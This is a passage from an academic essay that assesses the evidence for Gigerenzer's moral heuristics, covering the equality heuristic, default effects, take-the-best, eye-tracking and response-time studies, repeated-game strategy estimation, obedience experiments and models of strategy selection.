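In the original game all three explanations lead to $6, but small changes to the game make their predictions differ. Suppose Ben has already earned $4 in an earlier task and Anna has earned nothing. If she follows the equality heuristic, she still halves the $12. If she dislikes unequal outcomes, she gives him only $4, so that each of them ends up with $8.

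To test for fear of disapproval, researchers can have a computer decide half of the time and always give Ben nothing. Neither Ben nor the experimenter can then tell whether a person or the computer decided in any one case, but the researchers can still learn what people do as a group. If 75% of recipients get nothing, the computer accounts for 50 percentage points and human choices for the other 25, so half of the people who decided for themselves kept everything.

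If Anna can share the $12 with three strangers, the equality heuristic predicts that each of the four gets $3 and that as many people share as before. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people in larger groups care about the average gap between themselves and the others. A dollar given to one stranger narrows the gap with him by $2 and the gaps with the other two by $1 each, an average of $4/3, so people give only if their β is above 3/4. Someone with a β of 0.6 would split equally with one stranger but keep everything when there are three.

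| Change to the game | Equality heuristic | Dislike of unequal outcomes (β > 1/2) | Fear of disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $6 | $6, if observers expect it |
| Ben already has $4 | $6 | $4 | depends on what observers know |
| Nobody can trace the choice | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Three recipients | $3 each | $3 each if β > 3/4, otherwise $0 | $3 each, if observers expect it |

The equality heuristic does well here because it gives a definite answer in every row. It loses that advantage if its advocates can change its terms after the fact. For example, if Anna gives Ben $4 when he already has $4, they could say that she applied the heuristic to all $16.

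A similar problem arises if Anna did two thirds of the work that earned the $12 and keeps $8. Gigerenzer distinguishes equality from equity, which means dividing according to effort, time or input. He expects equity in relations based on costs and benefits, such as business. A researcher can test this idea by setting up a business partnership and predicting in advance that Anna will keep $8. If the researcher mentions equity only after seeing the result, they have added a rule to fit it.

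### What "keeping the default" covers

Research on defaults shows how much one label can hide. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, defaults shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a strong effect.

The effect of defaults varied widely around this average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts an earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like" with the variation in this meta-analysis, where I² was 98%. This means that chance differences between samples would account for about 2% of the variation between studies. Many of the studies found no effect, or found that making an action the default led fewer people to take it.

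*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers behind the meta-analysis, describes three ways a default can work. People may take it as advice from whoever set it (endorsement). Keeping it may be easier than switching (ease). Or they may feel they already have the option and be reluctant to give it up (endowment), which is a form of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing out on it. The researchers expected defaults that engage more of these channels to have larger effects, and found partial support for this.

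These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If people treat a default as advice, it should stop influencing them when they learn that it was chosen by a coin toss. If they are avoiding effort, the default should matter more when switching means filling in a long form, and hardly at all when everyone has to tick a box anyway. If they are reluctant to give something up, the default should matter more when they think of it as already theirs. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment is evidence that effort isn't the whole explanation, because the default mattered even though switching took no effort.

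Someone who literally followed the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it" would respond to none of these changes, because the rule depends only on whether there is a default. If most people followed it everywhere, default effects should not vary nearly as much as they do. An advocate can answer that the share of people who use the rule varies across settings. That may be true, but then whatever leads people to use the rule, rather than the rule itself, explains most of the variation.

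### Formal models and predicted inconsistencies

Gigerenzer and his colleagues have answered the general charge of vagueness. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over had complained that his group wrote as if heuristics never led to errors. Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2010) replied in *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies* that their models let researchers calculate how many errors a heuristic will produce, which nobody can do with a label such as "availability".

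One example is the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it scores higher. Suppose she recognizes half of the objects, knows nothing else about them, and is right 80% of the time when she uses the heuristic. With many objects, she will recognize exactly one of the two in about half of all pairs. In the other half she has to guess, and gets 50% right. Overall she will be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time and wrong 35% of the time.

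Another example is a rule managers use to identify customers who have stopped buying. They treat anyone who has bought nothing for nine months (six months at one company) as inactive. In three companies, the rule classified 83%, 77% and 77% of customers correctly, compared with 75%, 77% and 74% for a standard statistical model.

These are good answers to Evans and Over, but none of the examples is about morals, and the numbers measure how often a heuristic gives the correct answer. The objection to the moral rules is about how often they correctly predict what people do. The 83%, for example, doesn't show how often a manager's judgments follow the nine-month rule. For imitate-your-peers, the relevant figure would be the share of people whose choices differ from those of a peer group the researchers picked beforehand. Gigerenzer's 2010 essay contains no such figure. Marewski and colleagues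 also write that science does not progress through the "accumulation of marketable labels", and "imitate-your-peers" risks being such a label until someone supplies these figures.

In a reply that does deal with morals, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that heuristics can predict when people will seem inconsistent, whereas theories of stable traits or preferences can only record the inconsistency afterwards. They illustrate this with the priority heuristic for choosing between gambles. A person first compares the smallest amounts she could win, and takes the gamble with the larger minimum if the two differ by at least a tenth of the biggest prize. Otherwise she compares the chances of getting those minimums, and takes the gamble with the lower chance if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If they don't, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

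When she is offered either $5 for certain or a 5% chance of $100, the smallest amounts differ by only $5 and the chances of getting them by only five percentage points, so she takes the gamble. When she is offered either $95 for certain or a 95% chance of $100, the smallest amounts differ by $95, so she stops at the first step and takes the sure money. She follows the same rule both times but looks like a risk-taker in the first case and cautious in the second.

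Their moral examples are parents who divide attention equally and citizens who keep the default on organ donation. For the second example they cite *Beyond character*, a 2013 chapter by Fleischhut and Gigerenzer. Surveys that Gigerenzer reports in his 2010 essay show this pattern. In Denmark 69% of people said they were willing to donate, but only about 4% were potential donors. In Sweden the figures were 81% and 86%. The large gap is in Denmark, where the default is not to donate, as we would expect if people keep defaults. The rule therefore has some explanatory value here, and it could have more if researchers used it to predict what will happen when a country changes its law. But people who took the default as advice, or who never got around to changing it, would produce the same gap.

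Hertwig and Gigerenzer open their article with a study that is harder for them to explain. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson had theology students walk to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they were late, 10% offered help, compared with 63% of those with plenty of time. The result challenges the view that compassion is a stable trait, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer don't name a heuristic that would produce the difference. Being late did not change any default or give the students a different majority to copy. To explain the result by heuristics, they would have to specify a rule that hurried people use and others don't, and then show that it predicts who will help in other situations.

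## Evidence on the steps behind prosocial choices

A rule can correctly predict which people will help without describing how they decide, because different processes often lead to the same choice. Suppose a donor compares two charities on three yes-or-no cues, and the charities differ on all three. Take-the-best and tallying disagree only when the two less valid cues both contradict the most valid one, which happens in two of the eight possible patterns. If all eight patterns are equally common, take-the-best will correctly predict 75% of the choices of a donor who always tallies.

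Researchers can rule out some explanations from choices alone if they vary the situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. As Hertwig and Herzog point out, people often reject low offers from other people but are more inclined to accept them from a computer. Someone who cared only about the final amounts would treat both offers alike. But the result doesn't show whether people weigh the proposer's intentions against the money or follow a simple rule about insulting offers. To find out, researchers need other kinds of data, such as what people look at and how long they take to decide.

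### The dispute over take-the-best

Psychologists have tested take-the-best more thoroughly than any moral heuristic, so the dispute over it gives an idea of how much evidence a process model needs. In 2008 Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas argued in *Psychological Review* that the heuristic was psychologically implausible. *2008 Psych Review* (2009), a blog summary of the exchange, explains their reasoning.

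To look up cues in order of validity, a person must already know that order. Working it out from experience in Gigerenzer's standard example would mean checking nine cues on each of the 3,403 pairs formed by 83 German cities, a total of 30,627 comparisons. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had suggested in 1991 that people might keep track of frequencies in memory, but the critics cited studies that conflict with this idea. People would also need to register absences, such as a large city's lack of a football team, and they notice absences less readily than things that are present. The critics thought people might instead consider cues in the order they come to mind, with recent ones first.

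Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008) replied in *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition* that only a few heuristics order cues. People can also get an order from evolution, other people or their own learning, none of which requires automatic counting. They added that take-the-best uses the order a person believes in, which may not be the true one. The critics said this made the heuristic vague, deliberately echoing Gigerenzer's own complaint about Kahneman and Tversky. Gigerenzer and his colleagues answered that the order isn't arbitrary because people build it by sampling from memory. This answer helps only if researchers find out each person's order before they look at her choices.

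The reply shows that the heuristic is plausible. The objection about cue orders doesn't apply to Gigerenzer's four moral rules, since none of them ranks cues by validity. But people may rarely use a process even if it is plausible. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig made this point in a 2010 review, *Reconsidering "Evidence" for Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics*. Earlier reviews had described how accurate heuristics can be, but Hilbig thought the evidence they gave that people use heuristics was incomplete and methodologically flawed. He concluded that some heuristics sometimes predict behavior, that there is little or no evidence for others, and that the research does not show that people use heuristics pervasively.

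Experiments on the steps people follow have given mixed results. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks report three experiments that varied the task conditions. People used take-the-best more when information was expensive, when they knew the validities of the cues, and when the cues fully determined the outcome. But individuals differed widely, and much of their behavior broke the heuristic's rules, particularly the stopping rule, because they kept looking for information after finding a cue that settled the choice.

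Response times offer a different test. A person who retrieves cues from memory one at a time and stops at the first difference should take longer when that difference comes later in her search order. Someone who always adds up all the cues should not show this pattern. In 2007, Arndt Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reported that response times increased in this way among people whose choices fitted take-the-best. This is good evidence for step-by-step search because the researchers had not used response times to classify people.

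This is weaker evidence that people ignore the remaining cues. In a 2016 article whose title begins "Additional information is not ignored", Sebastian Dummel, Jan Rummel and Andreas Voss argue that people who decide as take-the-best predicts still take in the other information and have to inhibit it. The article is part of Dummel's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making*. If they are right, the heuristic correctly predicts the choice and roughly predicts the order of search, but it wrongly predicts that search simply ends.

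Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011), who support the heuristics approach, list three minimum criteria for such tests in *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*. Researchers should compare a heuristic with rival models, test it on individuals instead of group averages, and check whether people switch heuristics when the environment changes. The first two are fair standards for judging the studies of social choice, while the third concerns how people select a heuristic.

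Tomlinson, Marewski and Dougherty (2011), who include both a critic and an advocate of fast-and-frugal heuristics, point out in *Four challenges for cognitive research on the recognition heuristic* that the heuristic begins with the output of memory and doesn't model how people recognize anything. They also note that experiments usually show people the options on a screen, but in daily life people often have to think of them first. The recognition heuristic hardly applies to options people think of themselves, since they recognize all of them. Having to think of the options matters even more for moral behavior. A man who sees a stranger collapse gets no list of options, and whether he thinks of calling an ambulance may matter more than how he would rank it against walking on.

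### Judging fairness and dividing money

Few researchers have fitted formal heuristics to moral judgments. Coenen and Marewski (2009), in *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics*, asked people which of two companies had behaved more fairly in handling the consequences of the financial crisis. They compared three models: a weighted sum of all the cues, tallying, and a one-cue rule like take-the-best.

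All three models predicted people's judgments better than chance for most participants. This answers one of the study's questions by showing that researchers can model judgments of fairness with cues. But it gives little reason to think that people used the one-cue rule, because people who weighed everything would often give the same answers. The study compares competing models, as Brighton and Gigerenzer ask, but it can't identify the process people used because all three models passed the test.

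Eye-tracking has brought researchers closer to the decision process. Most eye-tracking studies of prosocial choices measure social value orientation, which is how much a person cares about someone else's payoff relative to her own. Researchers can express it as an angle. Zero means she considers only her own money, a positive angle means she will give some up to benefit the other person, and a negative angle means she will give some up to leave him worse off.

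In *Social value orientation and information search in social dilemmas*, Fiedler, Glöckner and colleagues (2013) reported two experiments, one in which people allocated money and one in which they could contribute to a public good. The further people's orientation was from pure selfishness, the longer they took to decide, the more information they inspected, and the more often their gaze moved to and from the others' payoffs. The pattern was similar whether they wanted to help the others or to do better than them. These changes were gradual, which the researchers took as a sign that people differ in the weights they give to their own and others' outcomes.

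This result is some evidence against the view that generous people follow one simple rule and selfish people another, since we might then expect two distinct patterns of search. But gradual differences can also arise if each person switches between simple rules. Suppose one person splits the money equally without further thought 30% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, and both otherwise take the most money for themselves. Their average search would differ by degree, even though neither ever weighs one consideration against another. Researchers would have to look at single decisions to distinguish switching from weighing.

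Maeda and Hashimoto (2026) tracked the eyes of 123 Japanese students who made six choices, each among nine ways of dividing money with an anonymous person. The choices did not affect anyone's pay. Based on their choices, 82 students counted as prosocial and 41 as "proself". Both groups looked longer at their own payoffs than at the other person's, but the proself group's attention was more skewed toward their own (p = .03). Prosocial students looked longer than proself students at both, by 0.45 standard deviations for their own payoffs and 0.65 for the other person's.

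A strictly frugal selfish rule would be to find the largest payoff for oneself and ignore the other column. The proself students did not follow this rule exactly, because they also looked at the other column, though they may not have used what they saw there. Maeda and Hashimoto describe the prosocial students as more deliberative and the proself students as relying on a faster heuristic. Longer looking is consistent with this description but doesn't establish it, because a student who follows the equality heuristic also has to read both columns to find the even split. Maeda and Hashimoto also mention that prosocial students shifted their gaze between the columns more often, but their results section gives no figures for these shifts.

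Other eye-tracking studies also link information search to choice. *Eye tracking social preferences* (2016) reports that how people divided money broadly matched the rule their eye movements implied. *Prosocial Preferences Condition Decision Effort and Ingroup Biased Generosity in Intergroup Decision-Making* (Rahal, Fiedler and De Dreu, 2020) reports two preregistered studies in which people were more generous to members of their own group and put more effort into searching for information when deciding about them. If favoring one's own group were only a quick reflex, we would expect less search in those decisions.

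### Generosity as a weighted sum

The main rival to a simple sharing rule is a process that weighs each person's payoff. Cendri Hutcherson, Benjamin Bushong and Antonio Rangel tested one in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* (2015). Participants in a brain scanner chose between amounts of real money for themselves and another person. In the model, a person accumulates noisy evidence of how much better one option is than the other, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. When the options are close in value, the evidence builds slowly and noise is more likely to determine the choice.

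A later study, *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, uses a version that is easy to write down. Participants accepted or refused a proposed allocation, and refusing left both people with $20. The evidence for the proposal at each moment is

V = w₀ + w_self × Self + w_other × Other + w_fairness × Fairness + noise

Self and Other are the changes from $20, in units of ten dollars. Fairness is minus the size of the gap between the two people. The constant w₀ is a general leaning for or against proposals.

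Suppose a proposal gives a woman $14 and a stranger $40, so that Self is −0.6, Other is 2 and Fairness is −2.6. If her weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and she has no general leaning, V averages −0.6 + 1 − 0.26 = 0.14. She will tend to accept, but slowly, and noise will sometimes lead her to refuse. If the stranger would get $60 instead, V averages −0.6 + 2 − 0.46 = 0.94, and the same decision process will lead her to make the generous choice quickly.

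Hutcherson and her colleagues found that their model captured people's choices, their response times and activity in several brain regions. It explains when generous choices are slower than selfish ones without assuming a contest between intuition and deliberation. It also implies, surprisingly, that some generous acts are mistakes. If someone cares much more about her own money than about the other person's, noise in the decision process will occasionally lead her to give money she would rather have kept.

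This process model is a serious competitor to the equality heuristic, and it uses all the information that the heuristic would leave out. It also has weaknesses that Gigerenzer would recognize. In the later study, the researchers varied how deserving and how needy the recipient was across six conditions, and estimated the constant and the three weights separately for each. This required 24 adjustable parameters, plus three more for the threshold, the starting point and the time spent on things other than deciding, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer criticized cumulative prospect theory for having five.

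Researchers in this field also tend to compare weighted models only with one another. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, a study in which weak alternating currents were applied to the brain, compared three models of choice. All three weighed a person's own interest against the other person's, and one added the total benefit to both. The comparison could not have favored a model that splits equally and stops, because none was included. The two kinds of model could be tested against each other because they predict different response times. Someone who looks for an even split should take about the same time whatever the stakes, whereas someone who weighs payoffs should slow down when the options are nearly equal in value to her.

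### Whether cooperation is the fast response

The best-known claim about response times is that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish on reflection. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued for it in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). They used a public goods game in which four strangers each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among the players, so each cent a player contributes gives her back only half a cent but gives the group two cents in total. People who decided faster contributed more. In further experiments, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

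Rand's explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and have reputations to protect. They therefore form a habit of cooperating, which they carry into one-off games with strangers until they reflect and realize that it doesn't benefit them there. This fits well with Gigerenzer's view that people carry simple social rules from one setting to another.

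The correlation between speed and giving is weak evidence because, as the weighted-sum model implies, people decide quickly when they strongly prefer either option. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015), Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr showed that they could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the amounts at stake. Once they took account of how strongly people preferred one option, neither selfish nor generous choices were systematically faster.

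Experiments with deadlines should avoid this problem, because people are assigned at random to hurry or wait. But many people miss the deadline, and excluding them reintroduces the problem. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40%, and a deadline changes nobody's mind. If researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, the remaining people in that group will have given 60%. Nearly everyone in the group told to wait complies, so the average there is 50%. The researchers will find a difference of ten percentage points even though the deadline didn't affect how much anyone gave.

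In a registered replication published in 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues combined 21 new experiments. About two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Among people who complied, those under pressure gave 10.4 percentage points more, but among all participants, they gave 0.4 points less. The difference among those who complied seems to come from excluding the others, not from time pressure. A defender of the hypothesis that intuition favors giving can argue that a deadline most people miss is a poor way to make them rely on intuition, so the experiments could have missed a small effect. Even so, the results remove the main reason for believing in a large one.

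Meta-analyses have disagreed about how much intuition promotes cooperation. Rand combined 67 studies in 2016, including some that used distraction or mental fatigue instead of deadlines, and found 17.3% more cooperation when researchers promoted intuition in games where cooperating doesn't pay. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020) and found a much smaller effect. There was no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments in which researchers had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Such instructions are a weak test of intuition, because participants may conclude that the experimenter wants them to be generous.

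Maeda and Hashimoto try to reconcile the hypothesis with their finding that prosocial people look longer. They suggest that such people have practiced attending to others so often that it has become an "automatized form of deliberation", which takes time but is habitual. They cite evidence that intuition promotes cooperation mainly among people who are already prosocial. That narrower claim is testable, but the idea of automatic deliberation is harder to test because both fast and slow generous choices would count as intuitive.

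Even a large effect of time pressure would not show which rule people follow. A person in a hurry could be dividing equally, doing what she thinks most people do, or acting simply because she likes the others. Her speed also would not show that she ignored information, because some psychologists think people can combine many cues quickly and automatically.

### Estimating strategies in repeated games

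Tit-for-tat needs a different kind of evidence because it can be observed only over several rounds. Economists study it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, introduced a widely used way of estimating people's strategies.

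The researchers first draw up a list of strategies. Each predicts a player's next move from what has happened so far. A player who uses "grim", for example, cooperates until her partner defects and then defects for good. Here are five rounds from an invented game, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | C | D | C | C | C |
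| Tit-for-tat predicts | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim predicts | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always defect predicts | D | D | D | D | D |
| Player's moves | C | C | D | C | C |

People make mistakes, so the method allows for a chance of error in each round. If that chance is 10%, someone using tit-for-tat would make exactly these moves with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For grim, which mispredicts two rounds, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007. For always defect, which mispredicts four, it is 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00009.

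A computer then searches for the error rate and the share of the population using each strategy that maximize the joint probability of all players' moves. If φₖ is the share of strategy k, the probability of one player's moves is Σ φₖ × P(moves | k), and the joint probability is the product of these sums over all players. If 12 of 20 people played like the one in the table and the other eight always defected, the estimate would be about 60% tit-for-tat, 40% always defect and 0% grim.

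In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the play. But the method assigns shares of play only to strategies on a list, so it counts people using any other strategy under whichever listed one looks most similar. Tit-for-tat, grim and unconditional cooperation also predict the same moves when two players cooperate throughout, so their shares depend on the few games in which somebody defects.

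Dal Bó and Fréchette checked the statistical method in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) by having people specify their strategies directly. Most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim, and the method recovered these choices fairly well, though only under certain conditions. This is better evidence for simple rules than any available for the equality heuristic. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added random errors to players' moves and found that successful players often did not punish a first defection. Gigerenzer describes a similarly forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

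### Process data on the four moral rules

Tit-for-tat has the strongest support of the rules in Gigerenzer's essay, because people seem to follow it in play and also choose it when they have to state a plan. But a player might make the same moves without a plan, by working out each time what her partner is likely to do next. Estimates of the share of players who use tit-for-tat can't distinguish between these two ways of deciding, and a player who states a plan because an experimenter asked for one may otherwise decide differently.

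Eye movements and response times have been recorded in tasks closely related to equal division. So far, a model in which people weigh payoffs fits these data at least as well as one in which they follow a rule of splitting equally. The most direct test would be to check whether people stop searching once they have found the even split.

The organ donation figures measure only outcomes, not what people considered. Some evidence on how people decide when there is a default comes from consumer choice. In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson, Daniel Goldstein and Kaiya Liu asked people to list their thoughts as they chose between two kinds of light bulb. People tended to think of reasons for the default bulb earlier and to think of more of them, which helped explain why they kept it. People would not need such reasons if they simply did nothing about a default.

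Gigerenzer's evidence that people imitate their peers, such as the virginity pledges, also consists of outcomes. Researchers could study the decision process by showing a person five boxes on a screen, each hiding one peer's choice, and recording which boxes she opens before she decides. If she wants to know only what the majority chose, she can stop once she has found three peers who made the same choice.

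## How one heuristic is chosen from many

Even if people follow each of Gigerenzer's four rules, the rules don't determine what someone will do when two of them lead to opposite acts. Psychologists call this the strategy selection problem. It matters especially for morality because Gigerenzer suggests that morally responsible action can be understood as the ability to choose a proper heuristic for the situation. Much of a person's moral competence would then depend on how she selects heuristics, which his theory does little to explain.

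A critic can put the problem as a dilemma:

1. In some situations, the heuristics in the toolbox recommend opposite acts.
2. If the theory doesn't specify which heuristic a person will use there, it fits whatever she does.
3. If she chooses by weighing the merits of each heuristic, she does the kind of calculation that heuristics were supposed to spare her.
4. If she chooses by another simple rule, she needs a way to choose that rule, and so on without end.
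5. So the theory is empty, or it is no longer frugal, or it leads to a regress.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because a regress only starts if people have several selection rules to choose from. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) defines a toolbox as a set of heuristics plus a single selector, which is itself an ordered list of cues. A person goes down the list and uses the heuristic attached to the first cue that is present. This is simple and requires no further rule, but researchers still have to find out what is on the list.

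### Obeying the experimenter or copying a peer

In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants gave fake shocks of supposedly increasing strength to a "learner", an actor in another room who first demanded to stop at 150 volts. In the best-known version, 79% of those who went past that point continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore tested 70 adults only up to 150 volts, which spared them the worst of the stress. Of the 40 people in the basic condition, 28 (70%) were willing to go on. The other 30 first saw an actor posing as a participant refuse to continue after the learner groaned at 90 volts. Of these, 19 (63%) were still willing to go on.

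Gigerenzer discusses this result as a possible conflict between two of his heuristics, following authority and imitating your peers. But his theory predicts neither figure. If everyone had followed the authority, 100% would have continued in both conditions. If everyone had imitated the peer, nobody would have continued in the second condition.

Neither heuristic explains why 30% of people stopped even when there was no peer to imitate. This is a problem for saying afterwards that 63% of the second group used the authority heuristic and 37% used imitation. If 30% of that group would have stopped anyway, the peer who refused changed the behavior of only about seven people in 100. Even that difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error for groups this small is about 22 percentage points in either direction.

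Milgram had found a much larger effect in a version with two actors who refused, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 participants (10%) went on to the maximum, compared with 65% in the best-known version. This study and the later one differed in too many ways to show why the refusers had more effect in Milgram's. But following imitate-your-peers would lead to refusal in both, because every peer refused, so the theory needs something besides that rule to explain the difference.

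A simple selector might be "if an authority is giving instructions, follow them; otherwise imitate your peers". It clearly predicts that everyone will continue, but more than a third of the people who saw the refusal did not.

### Letting the situation decide

Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler proposed in *Cognitive niches* (2011) that people choose only among the strategies they can apply in a given situation. This makes selection easier, because often only a few apply. Someone who has heard of neither of two cities can't use the recognition heuristic, and someone who remembers no facts about them can't use take-the-best. In *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies*, researchers used how often objects and facts appear together on the internet to predict how likely people are to remember the facts, and how quickly. This let them work out where each strategy applies before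 looking at anyone's choices.

The niche approach answers the objection that the toolbox can explain any behavior, as long as only one heuristic applies. The person doesn't have to calculate which heuristic to use, because her memory and surroundings limit which ones she can apply. Imitation has a niche in this sense, but Burger's participants could see both an authority and a peer, so the heuristics of obeying the authority and imitating the peer both applied.

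For social situations, Gigerenzer relies on Fiske's classification of relationships, which has four types:

| Relationship | How people treat one another | Heuristic Gigerenzer links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | as members of an undifferentiated group | none named |
| Authority ranking | as superiors and subordinates | follow the authority's requests |
| Equality matching | as equals who keep track of favors | divide equally |
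| Market pricing | by costs and benefits | divide in proportion to input |

Gigerenzer adds that people may obey without a real hierarchy, since a sign of authority such as a white coat can be enough. This account is a useful start because researchers can establish the relationship before they observe the behavior. For example, they could ask housemates whether they keep track of chores, then predict how the housemates will split a refund.

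However, people often stand in several relationships at once. Burger's participants were the experimenter's subordinates and the refuser's equals. A woman who hires her brother is both his boss and his sister. Fiske's scheme identifies these relationships but doesn't rank them, so explaining which heuristic a person uses still requires explaining which relationship prevails.

### Learning from success

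Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn from experience which strategy to use. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), which reflects how well it has done so far. The probability of using it is its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

After each decision, the person adds the payoff to the expectancy of the strategy she used. Suppose two strategies start with expectancies of 5 each, so she uses each with probability 0.50. If she uses the first and earns 3, its expectancy rises to 8, and the probability that she will use it next time rises to 8/13, or about 0.62.

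This rule avoids the regress because the person never has to decide how to choose a strategy. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, contrasts it with an older proposal that people compare the costs and benefits of strategies. He objects that they would need a strategy for making the comparison, and a way to select that strategy.

Rieskamp tested the learning rule on data from Newell, Weston and Shanks, who had asked 24 people to predict which of two shares would do better. Each correct answer earned 7 pence and each of the six cues cost 1 penny, so someone who bought all the cues could earn at most 1 penny, while someone who guessed would earn 3.5 pence on average. Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially leaned toward weighing all the cues, and that the average initial preference for this strategy was 0.59, against 0.41 for take-the-best. If they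 had compared costs with benefits, they should have been frugal from the start. They became more frugal with practice, as the learning rule predicts.

Such learning is harder in moral life. In Rieskamp's estimates, people began with expectancies equal to about 18 correct answers in total. If someone's initial expectancies were split 15 to 3, the weaker strategy would have to succeed 12 times before she was equally likely to use either. Few people face the same serious moral choice 12 times. It is also unclear what counts as a payoff. A participant who obeys the experimenter may gain his approval but lose her peace of mind, and the rule's predictions depend on which of these counts.

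Participants in Burger's obedience experiment decided once, without feedback, in a situation that was new to them. The learning rule would therefore have to predict their choices from their initial preferences. Rieskamp estimated such preferences from people's choices in the task itself. To predict obedience, researchers would instead need to measure beforehand how well following instructions had worked out for each participant.

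### Predicting costs and benefits

The learning rule has another limitation. It learns which strategy does best on average, but people can also adjust to the problem in front of them. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict from a problem's visible features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the highest value of

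expected benefit − (value of time × expected time)

Suppose some friends want to divide a restaurant bill fairly. Working out what each person ordered takes three minutes longer than splitting the bill equally. If they value their time together at $1 a minute, the extra time costs them $3. If everyone ordered similar meals and an equal split would be unfair by only $2, they should split equally. If one of them had only a salad and would overpay by $15, they should work out what each person ordered. They can tell which case they are in by glancing at the table.

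Lieder and Griffiths tested their model by teaching 100 people two methods of sorting lists of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly ordered lists, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. The participants then chose a method for each new list. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long, nearly ordered lists and 27% of the short ones. Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better, compared with 70.5% of simulated participants in Lieder and Griffiths's model. Rieskamp and Otto's rule failed because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the training lists, so the rule favored it for every kind of list.

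This is good evidence that people select strategies by the features of a problem, at least when they have practiced the strategies and can see the features. The model also avoids the regress, because people have already learned how much weight to give each feature and don't carry out a fresh analysis each time. Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could compute the weighted sum in a fraction of a second. But weighing and combining many cues is the kind of process that take-the-best was supposed to replace, so the account makes the choice of heuristic predictable but less frugal. This is harder for Gigerenzer to accept than for Lieder and Griffiths, who want to show that people make rational use of limited time.

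Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman offer a similar theory of moral thought, which they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists hold that what is right depends on what everyone affected would agree to. Nobody has time to negotiate every encounter, so people use quicker methods that usually lead to about the same result, such as following a rule or comparing everyone's gains and losses. It makes sense to think harder when the stakes are high or when a rule seems unlikely to give the result people would agree on. People in a queue normally follow "wait your turn" without thinking about it. But if someone only wants to ask for a napkin, the others may realize that nobody would object and let him go ahead.

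This theory comes closest to a selection rule for moral heuristics, because it supplies the measure of success that the learning rule lacks. It explains obedience less well. In Burger's experiment, the stakes seemed high, the situation was unusual and the learner plainly no longer agreed to the shocks. We might expect people to think harder and stop, but most were willing to continue. A defender could reply that the experimenter's pressure made it hard to think, or that people trusted him to have considered the learner's interests. Either may be true, but if researchers estimate how hard it was to think only after seeing what people did, the theory can fit any level of obedience.

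### Replacing the toolbox with one process

Rieskamp acknowledges that nobody can observe a person selecting a strategy. Researchers infer the strategy from what the person chooses and looks up, and he grants that a model without separate strategies might explain the same data better. The psychologist Ben Newell has argued for such a model, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. They adjust how much evidence they require instead of switching strategies.

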